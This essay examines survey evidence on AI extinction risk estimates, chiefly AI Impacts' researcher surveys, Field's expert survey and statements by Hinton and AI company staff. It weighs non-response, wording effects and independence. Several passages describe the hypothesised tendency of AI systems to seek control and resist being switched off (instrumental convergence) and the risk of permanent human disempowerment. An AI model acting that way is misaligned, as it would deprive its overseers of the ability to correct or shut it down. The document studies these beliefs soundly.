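No published study seems to have repeated the project with new participants. Experience in other fields suggests that the modest change in participants' views was not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scientists said after working with their opponents. By its count, about 34% described a change in belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group had learned when each side's theory holds, without deciding that either was wrong. Those scientists could run experiments together, whereas the AI forecasters mostly had arguments and each other's opinions.

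Firm beliefs can shift more when someone supplies specific facts. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* cites earlier research in which a personalised conversation with an AI substantially and lastingly weakened belief in conspiracy theories. A machine may seem less partisan than a person, but the paper's new experiments found that the conversations still worked when people thought the AI was human. This suggests that the content can matter even when the speaker might seem to belong to a rival group. But a false claim about a past event is easier to correct with facts than a forecast for 2100.

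The speaker may matter too. In an experiment reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people debated either a human or an AI and then guessed which. Those who thought they had debated an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view. The researchers stress that this is only a correlation. People may find it easier to concede to a machine, or they may decide that their opponent was a machine because they came to agree with it.

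A similar experiment on AI risk could give sceptics the same arguments but tell half of them that a superforecaster wrote them and the other half that an alignment researcher did. If the first half changed their views more, the difference would have to come from whom they trusted.

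## Do AI researchers outside effective altruism provide an independent check?

The concerned and sceptical forecasters each gave most weight to people like themselves, so a reader in neither group may want to ask someone else. Thousands of AI researchers have never been involved in effective altruism and know the technology well.

AI researchers provide an independent check on doom estimates if the effective altruism community did not recruit them, they have not copied its numbers, and they have evidence other than its arguments. A survey organiser can meet the first condition by choosing whom to invite. The other two are harder to meet now that newspapers regularly report that AI might kill everyone.

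Some expert surveys do not try to reach outsiders. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that 269 of the 272 experts in the MIT survey had worked on AI risk for at least two years, so they had already chosen the subject.

### AI Impacts' surveys

The largest surveys of outsiders come from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It invites people who have published at leading AI venues, whatever their views on AI risk. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the latest round and lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

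AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 in one journal or at one of five conferences. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

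The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the lowest quarter of answers were at or below 1%. An estimate of 10% is therefore ordinary among the researchers who replied, but 80% is far above most of their answers.

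The median had doubled from 5% in 2023, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People favour round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% even if only a small share of them change their answers.

Nine out of ten people invited to take the survey did not reply, and they may think differently from those who did. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* pointed out that the least speculative researchers might find the whole issue stupid and ignore the survey. Among those who answered, 51% put the risk at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, only 34% of the people invited would hold it. If they were three times as likely to reply, 26% would. The bias could also run the other way if worried researchers are busier or more tired of the question.

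In 2023 AI Impacts checked for this problem and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But such a check can only compare traits that are known for non-respondents, such as where they work, and not their opinion of AI risk. A better test would be to pay a random sample of non-respondents to answer just the extinction question.

The survey also probably underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. And AI Impacts is not a neutral outsider. Its blog includes a post called *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, so people who already take the danger seriously wrote the questions, though most respondents were outsiders.

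### How much the wording matters

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 survey framed its extinction questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that everyone who completed the survey considered outcomes like extinction in two ways, and that four questions produced similar results.

| What the 2023 question asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
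| The same outcome within 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| The long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |

These answers are close to one another, but not entirely consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the third outcome can't be more likely than the first, yet its median is twice as high. IFLScience reported that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, depending on the version of the question they saw.

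AI Impacts also asked for a percentage in all four questions, a format that may have inflated the public's estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The agreement between the four questions does not rule out a similar effect, because the format could have inflated the answers to all of them.

The survey's forecasts of AI progress vary even more with the wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. But when AI Impacts asked when people could automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so it is hard to see why the second date is 56 years later, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap either.

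The forecast date for machines that can do every task also moved quickly, from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. These researchers know a great deal about building AI, but many seem not to have had settled views about where it was going. Their 10% estimate is better evidence that they take the danger seriously than that the true probability is 10% and not, say, 3%.

A researcher who puts the risk at 10% does not necessarily spend much time worrying about it. When AI Impacts asked about dangers over the next thirty years, 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, but only 46% had that much concern about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That figure is consistent with the median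 of 10%, because people can take an unlikely catastrophe seriously and still worry more about something that is already happening.

### Where outsiders get their numbers

The 2016 survey recorded researchers' opinions before ChatGPT made AI risk a common subject in the news. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself and leaves humanity far behind, was probably wrong. That argument was central to the case that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made.

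This suggests that some researchers had reasons for concern that did not depend on the community's best-known argument. But the format alone may have produced the 5%. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and people who fill in several boxes tend to put a little in each. The survey also included an excerpt from Russell's argument that advanced AI might be dangerous, so even this early sample had some exposure to such arguments.

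AI Impacts asked the same researchers how much they had thought about when human-level AI would arrive. Grouping the doom estimates by these answers would show whether people who had thought more were more worried, but not why. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, from 2012–14, has the same limitation. Specialists in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7%. The first group may have learned something alarming, or people who were already alarmed may have been more likely to enter those fields.

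### Familiarity and concern

Field examined the link between knowledge and concern in his 2025 survey of 111 AI experts. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS, but he also invited about 100 doctoral students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. About 10% of the 1,090 people he emailed replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

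Despite its title, Field's survey mainly reports how far respondents agreed with nine statements, rather than their doom estimates. Most respondents (78%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is compatible with almost any doom estimate above zero. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

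Field also asked how well respondents knew certain AI safety concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract says 21% had "heard of" it, which understates how many had.) Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to say that people overstate the risks or that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves.

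Field suggests that some experts may be sceptical because they do not know the research. His figures fit that explanation, since learning why an AI might resist being switched off gives a person a new reason to worry. But the figures would look much the same if learning had no effect. Even among people who have never visited an effective altruist website, those who already find the danger plausible may be the ones who keep reading and pick up the vocabulary, while the others drop out.

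The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation between that knowledge and agreeing that researchers should be concerned was only 0.09.

A handful of safety researchers could account for much of even this correlation. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.57 for the statement that people overstate the risks, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they also scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, the difference between the two groups would produce a correlation of about −0.17, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other respondents. This assumes roughly the spread of answers that Field found. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show how much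 of it remains among outsiders.

Field's survey included an experiment that could separate persuasion from selection. Each respondent received one of four short texts at random, then answered questions about the nine statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology: a passage by Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

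The texts were assigned at random, so selection cannot explain any difference between the groups. If sceptical experts lacked only a little knowledge, the three warnings should have had a clear effect. But only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes. The experiment shows that a short passage doesn't transform experts' opinions, but it didn't test what a month of study would do.

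Experts who do not know the community's ideas are also useful because they are less likely to have copied its conclusions. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, the usual argument for that claim. So at least about one in seven respondents accepted the conclusion without knowing the argument by name. They may have worked it out for themselves or absorbed it from colleagues, newspapers or films.

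### Hinton, Bengio and other prominent researchers

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the outsiders people cite most often. They helped develop the methods behind modern AI and were famous for that work long before they warned about extinction. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he had once thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He was reacting to the abilities of new systems, which he was unusually well qualified to judge.

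Hinton's reasons are closer to the community's on the separate question of how such systems would behave. He has argued that an AI will seek more control because control helps it achieve almost any other goal. Bostrom and others had written about this idea, called instrumental convergence, years earlier. Hinton could have reached it independently, since it is not hard to think of, but an outside observer still has only one argument to assess.

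Prominent researchers also influence one another. In 2024 Hinton, Bengio and Russell co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in the journal *Science*, with many others. Counting each author as a separate witness would exaggerate the independent evidence it provides. More recently, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable to me", as NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported. He seems to be agreeing with someone else's figure, and 10% is close to the one Hubinger published in September 2026. If so, his answer is evidence that he finds the number plausible, not that he calculated it himself.

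Appeals to a few famous researchers are also open to selection, because the person making the appeal chooses whom to cite. Hinton and Bengio, who have both warned about the risk, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun, who thinks the risk is effectively zero. All three are outside effective altruism and have similar scientific standing, so their credentials can't settle which of them is right.

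A Swedish newspaper polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts on whether advanced AI will cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest estimates, from 60% to 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg. Others thought the risk was low, or that nobody knew enough to estimate it. The three professors may have reached their numbers separately, but colleagues have many chances to persuade one another, so mathematicians elsewhere would provide a better check.

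### People who work at AI companies

Employees of AI companies can see unreleased systems and internal test results, so they may have evidence that outsiders lack. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported both his resignation and Hubinger's estimate.

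But the employees who speak most about extinction often belong to the community whose estimates need checking. Hubinger worked at Yudkowsky's institute before he joined Anthropic. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports several of their views. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, but he is one of the five alignment researchers whose opinions the concerned forecasters had already said they would follow. Palisade also interviewed Kokotajlo, whom many forum users named as someone they deferred to on AI timelines. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss.

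Palisade acknowledges that its sample is not representative. It found interviewees through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Employees may also have reasons to overstate or understate the risk. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told the interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

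*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports more systematic interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know something that academics don't, or people who expect explosive growth may be keener to work where they think it will start. Interviewing the same people before and after they move to a company would help to separate these explanations. An anonymous survey of a company's entire staff would show whether Coxon was right about what his colleagues believe.

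### Support for safety or slower progress is not a doom estimate

Some surveys of outsiders measure which policies they want rather than how likely they think doom is. In 2016, 47% of machine learning researchers wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68% in a later survey, and in AI Impacts' latest round 72% wanted more safety research. But the 2021 paper's definition of safety included making AI more robust and trustworthy, which a researcher could want even if they thought extinction was impossible.

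Opinions about the pace of development are no better a guide. AI Impacts asked researchers which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. Yet 51% put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. If the people who answered each question were similar, at least one researcher in six put the risk that high without choosing a slower pace. Some may expect great benefits from AI, or doubt that slowing down would make it safer.

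People can also want AI development to slow down without expecting disaster. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers. Nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems, but 29% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be bad, and fewer than 10% expected it to be extremely bad.
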